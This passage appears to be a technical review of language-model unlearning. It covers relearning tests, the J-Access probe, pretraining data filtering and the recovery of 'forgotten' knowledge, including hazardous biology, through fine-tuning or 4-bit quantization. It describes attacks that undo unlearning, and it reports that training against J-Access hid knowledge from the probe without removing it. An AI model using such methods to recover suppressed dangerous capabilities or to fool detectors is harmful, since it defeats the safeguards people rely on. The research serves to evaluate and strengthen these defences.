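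The team then tested the effects of topic and sentence structure separately. They made a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model unlearn ten of TOFU's authors, retrained it on one of two sets of questions, and tested whether it could give those authors' full names. One set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about different authors' full names, in nearly the same words as the test questions. Retraining on the similarly worded questions brought back more of the lost names with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, it restored names within a few retraining steps, while retraining on the questions about the same authors recovered none.

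A control model trained without the ten authors never produced any of their names during 47 steps of retraining on either set. The names the unlearned model produced must therefore have come from its own weights, which is strong evidence of masking.

The losses on individual words suggest that the suppressor worked mainly by preventing the model from beginning the answer. TOFU's answers repeat stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is", and unlearning raised the loss on these phrases more than on the names. After retraining on similar questions restored the opening, the model also produced the name.

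Yoon and colleagues therefore paraphrased the forget set into many forms before unlearning, so that no single phrase could absorb most of the change. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, the same retraining no longer recovered any names. Unlearning on the paraphrases also did less damage to what the model knew about the other authors. But paraphrasing made the unlearning data less similar to the retraining data, lowering an edit-distance similarity score from 0.45 to 0.22. The names may be gone, or this retraining set may no longer match the suppressor. Retraining on a set as varied as the paraphrases would help tell which.

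Yoon and colleagues also compared two ways of retraining a model that had unlearned the authors through full fine-tuning. LoRA recovered the names faster and more completely than full fine-tuning, even though it trains far fewer parameters. The researchers suggest that this is because LoRA confines the update to a small set of low-rank parameters. But they used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning, a fifty-fold difference, so the result shows only that LoRA at one rate beat full fine-tuning at another. Equal rates would not have been fair either, because LoRA usually needs a higher one. A fair comparison would search for the best rate for each method.

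### Forecasting recovery with J-Access

The result of a relearning test is known only after the model has been retrained. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, asked whether a measurement of the unlearned model could predict that result. Their measure, J-Access, estimates how often a fact the model no longer states is still present inside it.

The Jacobian lens is a tool that shows which words a transformer's middle layer is pushing the model towards. At that layer, the model represents each position in the text as a vector h. The lens multiplies h by a matrix J, which approximates the average effect of the layer's activations on a later layer, and then applies the model's own output step to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.

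For each question, the researchers allude to a forgotten author without giving the name. If the model does not produce the name, they check whether any part of it ranks among the lens's ten highest-scoring tokens at any of the layers and positions they examine. The share of such questions on which it does is the access rate, A. They then compare three models on the same questions:

J-Access = (A_unlearned − A_never) / (A_original − A_never)

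A_original is the rate for the model before unlearning, and A_never is the rate for a model that was never trained on the forgotten authors. A score of 1 means the name is as accessible as it was before unlearning, and 0 means it is no more accessible than in the model that was never trained on it.

The team measured 398 publicly released models, unlearned by their developers on TOFU with eight methods. In 85% of them the names were more accessible than in the never-trained model, and the median J-Access was 0.69. The median was 0 for NPO and 1 for a method that trains the model to answer "I don't know". Scores also varied widely among models unlearned with the same method, so the training settings matter as well as the loss. The learning rate or the optimizer could therefore affect the scores.

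For the relearning test, Song and colleagues retrained some of these models on questions about some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the others. They counted a fact as revived if the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one rose to at least half the original model's overlap. They then subtracted the revival rate of the never-trained model, retrained in the same way, from each model's rate. This removes the kind of gain that Feng and colleagues had found in Phi-1.5.

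Across all the retrained models, J-Access had a Spearman correlation of 0.35 with later revival. Spearman correlations run from −1 to 1 and measure how well two rankings agree. Comparing only models unlearned with the same method, and pooling the eight results, gave a correlation of 0.45. The correlation rose to 0.71 with a version of J-Access that covers words from the answers as well as names. Models with higher scores also tended to recover in fewer steps, with a correlation of −0.70.

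J-Access forecasts revival least well among models that had passed TOFU's behavioural test for forgetting, where a forecast would be most useful. Its correlation with revival there was only 0.18. It also could not predict which facts would return. Given one fact that revived and one that did not, it ranked them correctly 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. Song and colleagues' explanation is that unlearning blocks a retrieval route that many facts share, so reopening the route for some facts reopens it for others, and what happens during retraining decides which ones return. This fits the suppressor that Yoon and colleagues found in TOFU's stock phrases.

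To check that the relearning test could tell thorough unlearning from superficial unlearning, the team used an independent measure of depth. It rests on activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one model run into another to find out which of them carry the knowledge. A depth score near 1 means that little usable knowledge remains inside the model. They picked deeply and shallowly unlearned models for each of two methods:

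| Unlearned model | Depth score | J-Access | Revival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, deep | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.025 |
| RMU, deep | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.000 |
| GradDiff, shallow | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.800 |
| RMU, shallow | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.695 |

The same loss function thus produced some models that recovered almost none of the knowledge they had lost and others that recovered most of it. The deep GradDiff model also scored higher on general performance than the shallow one, 0.56 compared with 0.44. However, all the unlearned facts had been taught through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found such facts easier to remove than those learned in pretraining.

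J-Access failed as a training target. Adding a penalty for a high score to the unlearning loss lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.55, but the revival rate rose from 0.283 to 0.387 and the depth score barely changed. The penalty had made the knowledge harder to detect with the lens without removing it. A low J-Access score is therefore evidence of removal only if nobody has trained the model to lower it.

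### Models that never learned the material

The definition of removal requires a comparison with models that never learned the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) built such models by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents related to biological threats. The stricter of their two filters dropped every document with at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the main pretraining corpus. Filtering did not reduce the models' performance on unrelated subjects.

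The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted this more than an order of magnitude better than models protected after pretraining. The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations when the unwanted topic comes up.

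Fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. General articles could not have taught the model the answers, so circuit breaking had only masked them. The filtered models had no masked knowledge to recover, though they could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt.

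Glarou and Jaggi's DETER experiments do not necessarily contradict this resistance, because the domains, model sizes and criteria for recovery differ. Their filtered billion-parameter model needed 0.10 million tokens to predict the text of medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did. O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood three thousand times as many tokens, but were tested with questions about biology.

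In their own results, these criteria disagree. Before fine-tuning, the filtered 521-million-parameter model's loss on correct answers to medical questions was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's. When its loss on medical papers matched the unfiltered model's, the gap on the questions was 1.54. The filtered model had caught up on the papers without improving on the questions, probably because style and common vocabulary account for much of the loss on such text. A relearning test based on text loss can therefore indicate that a capability has returned while the factual knowledge is still missing.

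DETER adds gradient ascent to filtering. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, it takes one ascent step on medical documents that the filter removed, at three to five times the ordinary learning rate. Its advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from threefold at 113 million parameters to fourfold at 224 million, 14-fold at 521 million and about twentyfold at a billion.

The timing of the gradient ascent made most of the difference. At 521 million parameters, gradient ascent on the same documents after pretraining increased the training needed to relearn the material by only 6%, although it damaged general performance slightly more than DETER did. Spreading the ascent through pretraining apparently let the rest of the network adapt to it, whereas ascent on a finished model left most of the network unchanged. DETER's advantage extended to medical questions. When the DETER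 model matched the unfiltered model on medical papers, its loss on medical answers was still 2.32 higher. Even so, the billion-parameter DETER model caught up on medical papers after training on only about 0.01% as many tokens as in pretraining.

Lee and colleagues found a way to approach the resistance of a filtered model without filtering the whole corpus. They unlearned a model with an ordinary method and then trained a randomly initialized network to copy its outputs. The copy relearned much more slowly than the unlearned model, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. To save compute, they also tried starting the copy from a damaged version of the unlearned model:

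θ_start = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β N

N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old network the noise replaces. A higher α made the network more resistant to relearning but also slower to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched retraining on filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

### The tester's learning rate and budget

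A tester can wrongly conclude that knowledge is gone if the learning rate for retraining is too low or too high. Retraining at too low a rate may run out of steps before it undoes a suppressor, and too high a rate may damage the model before the knowledge reappears. Deeb and Roger therefore tried six learning rates, measured accuracy after each of six passes through the data, and kept the best result. Lee and colleagues likewise tried several rates and reported the strongest recovery.

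Trying more fine-tuning settings can reverse a finding that a defence works. RepNoise is a defence that adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material to make fine-tuning harder. When Deeb and Roger searched a wide range of learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much from a RepNoise model as they did by fine-tuning the original. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes similar reversals for RepNoise and another defence, TAR, after other researchers changed the random seed, the learning-rate schedule or the fine-tuning data.

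A fair comparison of how quickly models relearn should use the fastest learning rate for each model. In Glarou and Jaggi's 113-million-parameter models trained with AdamW, the filtered model relearned fastest at 5 × 10⁻⁴ and the DETER model at 10⁻³. Testing both at the lower rate would have made DETER look more resistant than it was. Glarou and Jaggi searched for each model's fastest rate and confirmed that the neighbouring rates were slower. The relearning optimizer also matters, since AdamW was slower than Muon at retraining models pretrained with Muon. Experiments that compare optimizers or sharpness-aware methods for unlearning need the same search, because each optimizer or method may leave a model that relearns fastest at a different rate.

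O'Brien and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for both full fine-tuning and LoRA. That is a fifth of the rate at which LoRA worked well for Yoon and colleagues, so a wider search might have found a rate at which the filtered models learned faster.

A never-trained control can show whether a long run has uncovered old knowledge or taught it afresh, but for a developer who wants to release the weights, the total effort needed to restore the knowledge matters more. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They expect getting good training data to be harder than running more steps. The WMDP datasets and questions, a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to make.

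## Learning rate and the return of knowledge after quantization

Retraining an unlearned model can always teach it something new, which complicates every relearning test. Quantization avoids this problem because it only rounds the model's weights to lower precision, and rounding cannot teach a model a text such as Harry Potter. Developers usually release language models with 16 bits per weight, and many users convert them to 8 or 4 bits to run them on cheaper hardware. If a model recites a supposedly forgotten passage after the conversion, the passage must still have been in its weights. Whether that happens depends partly on how far unlearning moved the weights, and therefore on the learning rate.

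### How rounding can undo unlearning

Suppose a group of weights spans −0.08 to 0.08 and a 4-bit quantizer spaces its sixteen levels evenly across that range. Neighbouring levels are then 0.16/15, or about 0.0107, apart, and each weight rounds to the nearest one. Adam's learning rate roughly limits how far a weight can move per step, so 100 steps at 10⁻⁵ move it by about 0.001 at most. If the weights lie at random positions between the levels, no more than about 9% of them will round to a new level, and the rest will round to the same value as before unlearning. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the limit over 100 steps is 0.01, and up to 94% could change level. An 8-bit quantizer has 256 levels only 0.0006 apart, so even a move of 0.001 can change the level a weight rounds to.

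The few weights that cross a boundary jump a whole level, about ten times as far as unlearning moved them. The average change across the group therefore stays at about 0.001, but it comes from a scattered tenth of the weights. Those jumps may not add up to the same effect on the output, so the arithmetic shows only a risk that unlearning will fail.

Real quantizers set the levels separately for each small group of weights, and the levels need not be evenly spaced. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) lists the levels of NF4, a common 4-bit format that packs them more tightly near zero, where most weights lie. If the largest weight in a group is 0.08, the gaps between levels range from 0.006 near zero to 0.024 at the negative end. Other quantizers, such as GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to reduce the error that rounding causes in the model's output.

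Weights also usually move much less than the limit, because their gradients keep changing sign. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) found that unlearning with all weights trainable moved under 1% of the weights in a one-billion-parameter Llama model by half a 4-bit step or more. A smaller move can still take a weight across a quantization boundary if the weight starts close enough to it.

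One of Sadhu and colleagues' results shows that the size of the weight changes does not by itself determine whether quantization restores unlearned knowledge. After gradient ascent on all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, they measured a typical change of 0.0000012 per weight. The smallest gap between quantization levels in the layers they examined was about a thousand times larger, so only about one weight in a thousand should have rounded to a different level than before unlearning. Yet 4-bit quantization raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions only from 26.0% to 31.0%, compared with 76.3% before unlearning and 25% for guessing. The unlearning was hardly a success, though, because it also wrecked the model's general knowledge.

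### The 2024 demonstration

Zhang, Wang and colleagues made the problem widely known in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). They took seven-billion-parameter models that MUSE's developers had fine-tuned on BBC news or the Harry Potter books, and trained them to unlearn that material using AdamW at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The forget loss was gradient ascent or NPO. Most runs also protected the retain set, either through ordinary training on it (GDR) or by penalizing departures from the original model's predictions (KLR).

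On average across the methods with such protection, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose when run at full precision, and 83% when quantized to 4 bits. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the books matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
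| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent + GDR | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent + KLR | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO + GDR | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO + KLR | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

The score of the retrained model, which serves as the control, barely changed, so quantization does not make every model better at reciting Harry Potter. The gradient-ascent model with KLR scored 13% as high as the original model before quantization, and 89% as high once both were quantized to 4 bits. Its score on retain-set questions also rose from 33.7 to 51.3, close to the quantized original's 50.5. Rounding had brought the whole model back towards the original, including abilities that unlearning had damaged by accident.

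This is strong evidence of masking, because the knowledge returned without retraining and without any Harry Potter text beyond the test prompts. On the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ gave nearly the same results as plain rounding. Gradient ascent without any protection scored 0 at every precision, but this doesn't show that it resists quantization, because the model could no longer answer questions about the retain set either.

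Zhang and colleagues attributed the return of knowledge after quantization to the small learning rate and the pressure to preserve other abilities, which together keep the weights close to their original values. They therefore raised the learning rate to 10⁻⁴. To limit the damage, they trained only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forget set, roughly the top 10% or 1% of modules, depending on the method. Afterward, the two KLR models scored about 16 on the books at 4 bits, down from over 70, and the two GDR models scored 0.

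At the higher learning rate, one of the GDR models lost nearly all its ability to answer trivia questions. Both KLR models kept much of their retain-set knowledge at full precision but lost about a quarter of it at 4 bits. The team also changed which weights were trainable and retuned the weight on the retain loss, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the learning rate.

A run at 10⁻⁴ with every weight trainable comes closer to isolating the learning rate. With three of the four methods, it reduced the retain-set score to between 0 and 1.6, so those models were useless with or without rounding. NPO with GDR kept a score of 54.2 and would have been the best test, but Zhang and colleagues give no 4-bit results for it. Their experiments support the claim that larger changes survive rounding better, but do not show how much of the improvement came from the learning rate alone.

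Later work has found that how much knowledge returns depends heavily on the unlearning method. *QUAIL* (2026) again reports recovery above 80% in some settings, and adds a loss that pushes the unlearned model's outputs further from the original model's. *KUDA* (2026), which unlearns by shifting internal representations, finds no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, though its models lose some general ability at 4 bits. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the score on questions about the forgotten news rose by 9.4 points to 28.8 at 4 bits, while the score for the books fell by 5.4 points.

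### Unlearning with LoRA before quantization

LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so its weight changes might be large enough to survive quantization. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, tested this on the same benchmark with Llama 2 7B. They trained LoRA matrices at 10⁻⁴ or 7 × 10⁻⁴, added them to the original weights, and then quantized the result. The order matters because LoRA matrices left separate and unquantized would not be rounded.

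They argue that restricting the change to a low rank protects the model's other abilities, so the learning rate can be higher, and that LoRA's scaling factor enlarges the change further. They add that training only chosen layers can concentrate the change, although their search favoured applying LoRA to all the linear layers.

The table gives scores for the Harry Potter books, at 16 bits and then at 4.

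| Model | Reciting the books | Questions on the books | Questions on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7 → 94.8 | 47.1 → 36.4 | 69.6 → 51.1 |
| NPO + GDR, full fine-tuning | 54.6 → 41.2 | 33.4 → 25.6 | 60.1 → 50.2 |
| NPO + GDR, LoRA | 22.7 → 20.3 | 36.6 → 36.6 | 59.7 → 58.1 |
| Gradient ascent + KLR, full fine-tuning | 0.0 → 0.0 | 34.6 → 23.6 | 62.1 → 44.1 |
| Gradient ascent + KLR, LoRA | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 62.2 → 50.3 |

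With NPO and GDR, the 4-bit LoRA model scored almost 8 points higher on the retain set than the fully fine-tuned one and recited less of the books. But knowledge of the books had not returned in the fully fine-tuned models either. Their scores on the forgotten material fell at 4 bits, along with their other scores, much as the original model's did. The study therefore shows that LoRA preserved general ability through quantization, rather than that it prevented knowledge from returning. On the news articles, the LoRA model with NPO and GDR forgot less than the fully fine-tuned one, with a recitation score of 37.8 against 23.9 at 4 bits.

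Abitante and colleagues did not run full fine-tuning at LoRA's learning rates, so they cannot separate the effect of the rate from that of the low rank. The same rate also allows different weight changes in the two methods. With a rank of 16, a scaling factor of 1, and initial entries of about 0.01 in the matrix A, 100 Adam steps at 10⁻⁴ can bring an entry of B to 0.01 and an entry of A to 0.02. A weight in the merged matrix has then moved by at most 16 × 0.01 × 0.02, or about 0.003, whereas full fine-tuning at the same rate could move it by 0.01. At 7 × 10⁻⁴, the limit for LoRA rises to about 0.09, because both matrices grow. Whether LoRA's changes exceed the 4-bit spacing therefore depends strongly on which of the two rates a run used and on how close its weight changes came to these limits.

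### How far the learning rate can rise

If a higher learning rate makes unlearning more likely to survive quantization, it matters how much of an increase a model can tolerate. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examine this in detail for mathematical reasoning in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could verify as correct. They then used 50 steps of gradient ascent to make the model worse at three types of harder problem: counting and probability, geometry, and number theory.

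Their method trains only 96 of the model's 112 attention matrices, chosen mainly by how reinforcement learning had changed them. For comparison, they also trained all the weights. Each cell gives the number of problems solved, out of 150 in the forget set, 200 of other types in the retain set, and 256 school problems.

| Learning rate | 96 attention matrices | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 45 / 77 / 188 | 45 / 77 / 188 |
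| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 41 / 79 / 188 | 42 / 80 / 184 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 37 / 76 / 190 | 22 / 56 / 172 |
| 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 37 / 78 / 185 | 0 / 7 / 13 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 28 / 71 / 182 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 / 12 / 58 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

With the restricted method, raising the rate from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ increased forgetting, reducing the number of problems solved from 41 to 28. The model also solved 8 fewer problems in the retain set and 6 fewer school problems. Raising the rate by another 50% destroyed the model. With all weights trainable, the model collapsed at 7 × 10⁻⁶, and no rate gave substantial forgetting without substantial damage elsewhere. Small differences in the table mean little, since three models trained with the restricted method at 5 × 10⁻⁶ solved 37, 37 and 41 problems.

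Zhou and colleagues did not quantize or retrain their unlearned models, but we can compare their learning rates with the rounding example above. Fifty Adam steps at 10⁻⁵ move a weight by at most 0.0005, about a twentieth of the spacing in that example. The restricted method broke down soon after that. For this model and loss, a learning rate high enough to move most weights across a 4-bit boundary would have ruined the model long before they crossed it.

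The forgetting was also less specific than the study's title suggests. The model solved 34 problems before either kind of training, 43 after training on worked solutions, and only 2 more after reinforcement learning. Unlearning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ left it solving 28, so it had also reduced ability from pretraining. Even when the model solved fewer problems, it had not necessarily lost the answers. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, both methods made the steps of the correct solution less probable but its final answer more probable.

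### What surviving quantization proves

If a model stays unlearned at 4 bits, rounding did not reverse the change made by fine-tuning, but that change could still suppress the capability without removing it. In the two-weight network described earlier, gradient flow took the store from 5 to 4.90 and the gate from 1 to 0. Rounding both to the nearest half gives 5 and 0. The output is still 0, so the unlearning survives even though rounding has returned the store to its original value.

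Sadhu and colleagues found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B with LUNAR, a method that trains a single matrix to steer the model towards the internal state it has when it cannot answer. LUNAR lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 76.3% to 62.1%. After quantization to 4 bits, accuracy was 63.8%, so nearly nine tenths of this modest drop remained. They also traced which connections in the network contributed to the correct answers before and after unlearning. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 roughly means that the original contributions have collapsed, LUNAR scored 0.04. LUNAR edits a matrix outside the traced layers, which partly explains the low score but also makes it a good example of suppression that remains after quantization.

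A developer can also directly make fine-tuning changes survive quantization. Sadhu and colleagues' method, MANSU, enlarges small weight changes after training so that they cross a 4-bit boundary. Their tracing suggests that MANSU also alters the original mechanism, but they report no relearning test, and enlarging a change would help it survive quantization just as well if it only suppressed the capability. J-Access had the same weakness when used as a training target.

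As with a relearning test, the return of knowledge after quantization is strong evidence that it was masked, but its failure to return is only weak evidence that it was removed. Lang and colleagues used both quantization and retraining to compare models unlearned with different optimizers.

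## Less precise optimizers and more durable unlearning

Zhang and colleagues found that unlearning at a higher learning rate was more likely to survive quantization, which suggested that other training settings might matter too. In October 2025, Lang and colleagues published an experiment in which they kept the unlearning losses the same, changed the optimizer, and then quantized or retrained the unlearned models. Optimizers that use less information about the gradient often produced unlearning that was harder to reverse.

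### Ranking optimizers by the information they use

Lang and colleagues call the amount of information an optimizer uses its grade. The highest-grade optimizer they tested was Sophia, which estimates the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. Adam comes next, then 8-bit Adam, which they describe as Adam with its gradient information rounded to 8 bits. signSGD (another name for sign descent) and signAdam keep only the sign for each weight, which is one bit. signAdam takes the sign of Adam's update, and since dividing by √v never changes a sign, its updates are the same as Signum's. Zeroth-order methods have the lowest grade because they use only values of the loss, not its gradient. The study did not include Muon.

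The first comparison used NPO on the MUSE benchmark. At full precision, models unlearned with Sophia, Adam, 8-bit Adam and signAdam had forgotten the material to a similar degree. After 4-bit quantization, the Sophia model recovered the most, followed by the Adam model and then the two models trained with compressed gradients, which matches the ranking. However, the team describes a learning-rate search for Adam and the compressed optimizers but not for Sophia, so a badly chosen rate could partly explain Sophia's poor result.

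### Estimating a gradient from loss values

A zeroth-order method shifts all the weights slightly in a random direction and measures the loss, then shifts them equally far the opposite way and measures it again. The difference shows how steep the loss is in that direction. With q random directions, the estimate is

∇̂f(x) = (1/q) Σᵢ [(f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x − μuᵢ)) / 2μ] uᵢ

Here x is the vector of weights, f is the unlearning loss, uᵢ is a random direction, and μ is the size of the shift. The optimizer uses ∇̂f in place of the gradient.

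On average, this estimate follows the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the mean of the ordinary loss over random shifts of the weights:

f_μ(x) = E[f(x + μu)]

The reason is easiest to see when u is normally distributed. Then f_μ(x) is the average of f under a bell curve centred on x. Changing x moves the curve but not f, so only the curve needs differentiating, and its derivative is the curve times u/μ. Hence ∇f_μ(x) = E[f(x + μu) u]/μ. Since u and −u are equally likely, the gradient also equals −E[f(x − μu) u]/μ, and the average of the two expressions is the expected value of the estimate. Lang and colleagues used directions of length 1 to reduce noise. This multiplies the result by a constant and changes the shape of the region over which the loss is averaged, but the argument is otherwise the same.

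Lang and colleagues argue that a model trained on the smoothed loss should tolerate small changes to its weights, including those from rounding or retraining. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (2025) gives some theoretical support by proving that, for convex functions, this kind of gradient estimate leads to the minima with the lowest average curvature. But unlearning losses for language models are not convex, and the number of steps in the guarantee grows with the fourth power of the number of weights. For seven billion weights that is about 10³⁹, while Lang and colleagues used at most 1,000 steps.

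Unlearning with a zeroth-order optimizer is less precise than with Adam, so the team also built a hybrid. It starts with Adam, switches between Adam and a zeroth-order optimizer called AdaZO after a fixed number of steps (usually 20), and always ends with AdaZO. The Adam steps do most of the precise unlearning, and the AdaZO steps are meant to make it durable.

### Results after quantization

The table gives the scores for the Harry Potter books with NPO, at full precision and then at 4 bits. Randomized smoothing trains on a smoothed loss but uses ordinary gradients.

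| Optimizer | Reciting the books | Questions on the books | Questions on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Adam | 0.0 → 48.5 | 0.0 → 34.8 | 53.7 → 51.0 |
| signSGD | 0.0 → 15.6 | 0.0 → 20.6 | 44.5 → 42.0 |
| signAdam | 0.0 → 30.7 | 0.0 → 25.8 | 35.9 → 52.5 |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.0 → 34.5 | 0.0 → 23.4 | 54.6 → 49.9 |
| Zeroth-order | 20.7 → 16.2 | 23.9 → 16.4 | 36.6 → 21.1 |
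| Hybrid | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 54.8 → 38.5 |

The Adam model regained more than half of the quantized original's recitation score, and the signSGD model regained much less. Zhang and colleagues report that a model retrained without the books scores about 14 on this test. The signSGD model could therefore have risen to 15.6 without recovering any memorized text, but the Adam model's rise to 48.5 shows that some memorized text came back.

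With GradDiff, the 4-bit recitation scores were 60.5 for Adam, 36.5 for signSGD, 23.9 for signAdam, 11.5 for the zeroth-order method and 0 for the hybrid. On the BBC news articles, signAdam again beat Adam with both losses, scoring 14.4 against 34.0 with NPO and 11.8 against 26.2 with GradDiff. signSGD did slightly better than Adam with NPO, at 29.4, but not with GradDiff, at 27.2. signAdam therefore resisted quantization better than Adam in all four combinations of dataset and loss, and signSGD did so in three.

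Zeroth-order training produced higher recitation scores than Adam at full precision, because it had unlearned less, but its scores fell at 4 bits instead of rising. Much of this resistance to quantization came with a general loss of ability. In the table, the zeroth-order model's score on questions about the books is 78% of its retain-set score at 4 bits, compared with 73% for the original model. By that measure, its knowledge of the books had not fallen any more than its other knowledge. The GradDiff version was more selective, scoring 4.0 on the books and 11.0 on the retain set.

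The loss did not extend to every test. On the three general benchmarks that the team reported for the books, the model averaged 36.2 before unlearning. After unlearning with NPO, it averaged 32.9 with the zeroth-order optimizer and 27.2 with Adam. With GradDiff the order reversed, and the averages were 28.1 with the zeroth-order optimizer and 32.6 with Adam.

With both losses, the hybrid still forgot the books perfectly at 4 bits, while its retain-set scores fell about as much as the original model's. It did less well on the news. With GradDiff, its score on questions about the forgotten articles rose from 25.7 to 40.0, closer to the Adam model's 48.2 than to the zeroth-order model's 15.8.

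### Results after relearning

To test relearning on MUSE, Lang and colleagues retrained each model for 100 steps on part of the forget set and reported the results in plots. One version of their paper also has a table whose column headings suggest scores after an attack, but another version labels the same numbers as scores after quantization.

signSGD and signAdam, which had helped against quantization, only occasionally did better than Adam in this test. Randomized smoothing did best among the methods that use ordinary gradients. The zeroth-order models had the lowest scores on the forgotten material after retraining, for both datasets and both losses, even though they had recited more of it than the others before retraining. The hybrid also recovered much less than Adam. It beat sharpness-aware minimization too, a method designed to make unlearning withstand changes to the weights. On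 the books, the hybrid kept its advantage when the retraining used the retain set instead of the forget set.

On WMDP, the team used RMU or NPO to unlearn biological knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, and then retrained it on 40 samples from the forget set for several passes. The zeroth-order models looked worse than the rest before retraining. After retraining they looked better than Adam's, and with enough passes they recovered less of the knowledge than the hybrid. The loss of general ability is hard to judge. With RMU, the average over the same three general benchmarks was 41.5 for the zeroth-order model and 53.4 for Adam, but with NPO the averages were 41.1 and 33.1, respectively. Some columns in the table of these averages don't match the detailed book scores, so the WMDP entries may also be misplaced.

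TOFU's control is a model trained without the forgotten authors. The table shows NPO's results before retraining. Probability is how likely the model is to produce the forgotten answers, overlap is how closely its answers match the correct ones, and utility is how well it performs on everything it should keep.

| Model | Probability | Overlap | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.0 | 99.8 | 63.2 |
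| Never trained on the authors | 14.8 | 39.9 | 61.3 |
| Adam | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.2 |
| Zeroth-order | 30.4 | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| Hybrid | 0.0 | 1.8 | 61.5 |

Both the zeroth-order model and the hybrid stayed below Adam throughout retraining. The hybrid had the better combination of forgetting and utility, but its near-zero scores are unlike the control's. The control gets part of each answer right by guessing and using common phrases, while the hybrid's overlap of 1.8 means that its answers lack even these partial matches. The zeroth-order model's overlap was close to the control's, although its probability was twice as high.

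### The separate basin

Lang and colleagues suggest that zeroth-order training reaches a different basin, a region of low loss separated from others by higher loss. To test this, they mixed the weights of two unlearned models:

θ(α) = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from one model to the other. If the scores stay steady along the way, the two models probably lie in the same basin. The scores stayed steady between Adam and either sign-based method, but not between Adam and the zeroth-order method.

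The result supports the idea that zeroth-order training reaches a different solution from Adam, but it is weak evidence of a barrier between the two. In the NPO experiment on the books, the Adam model scored 0 for recitation and the zeroth-order model scored 20.7, so the score had to change between them even if the path was smooth. If there were a barrier, some mixtures of the two models would do worse than both. The test also compares two unlearned models, while resistance to relearning depends more on the path from an unlearned model back to the original.

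Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues had examined that path in small image classifiers earlier in 2025, in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They used a range of methods to make the models unlearn unusual pictures of airplanes, then fine-tuned the models on only the remaining pictures. With several methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. A model trained from scratch without those pictures stayed near 50%, so the recovery came from information left in the weights.

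There was a barrier between the original model and the one trained from scratch, but none between the original and the models produced by the most easily reversed methods. However, a method that deliberately created a high barrier resisted relearning less well than methods that moved the weights a long way. The distance between the original and unlearned weights predicted resistance to relearning better than the barrier did. Lang and colleagues' optimizers may therefore have differed mainly in how far they moved the weights.

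### Could larger weight changes explain the gains?

The experiment did not control for how much each optimizer changed the model. On MUSE, the team tried learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for Adam and the sign-based methods, but from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the zeroth-order method and the hybrid. Adam made one pass through the books, while the zeroth-order method and the hybrid could run for up to 1,000 steps. In both cases, the team chose settings partly by performance on the retain set. On TOFU, it fixed Adam's learning rate at 10⁻⁵ and tried rates up to five times that for the others.

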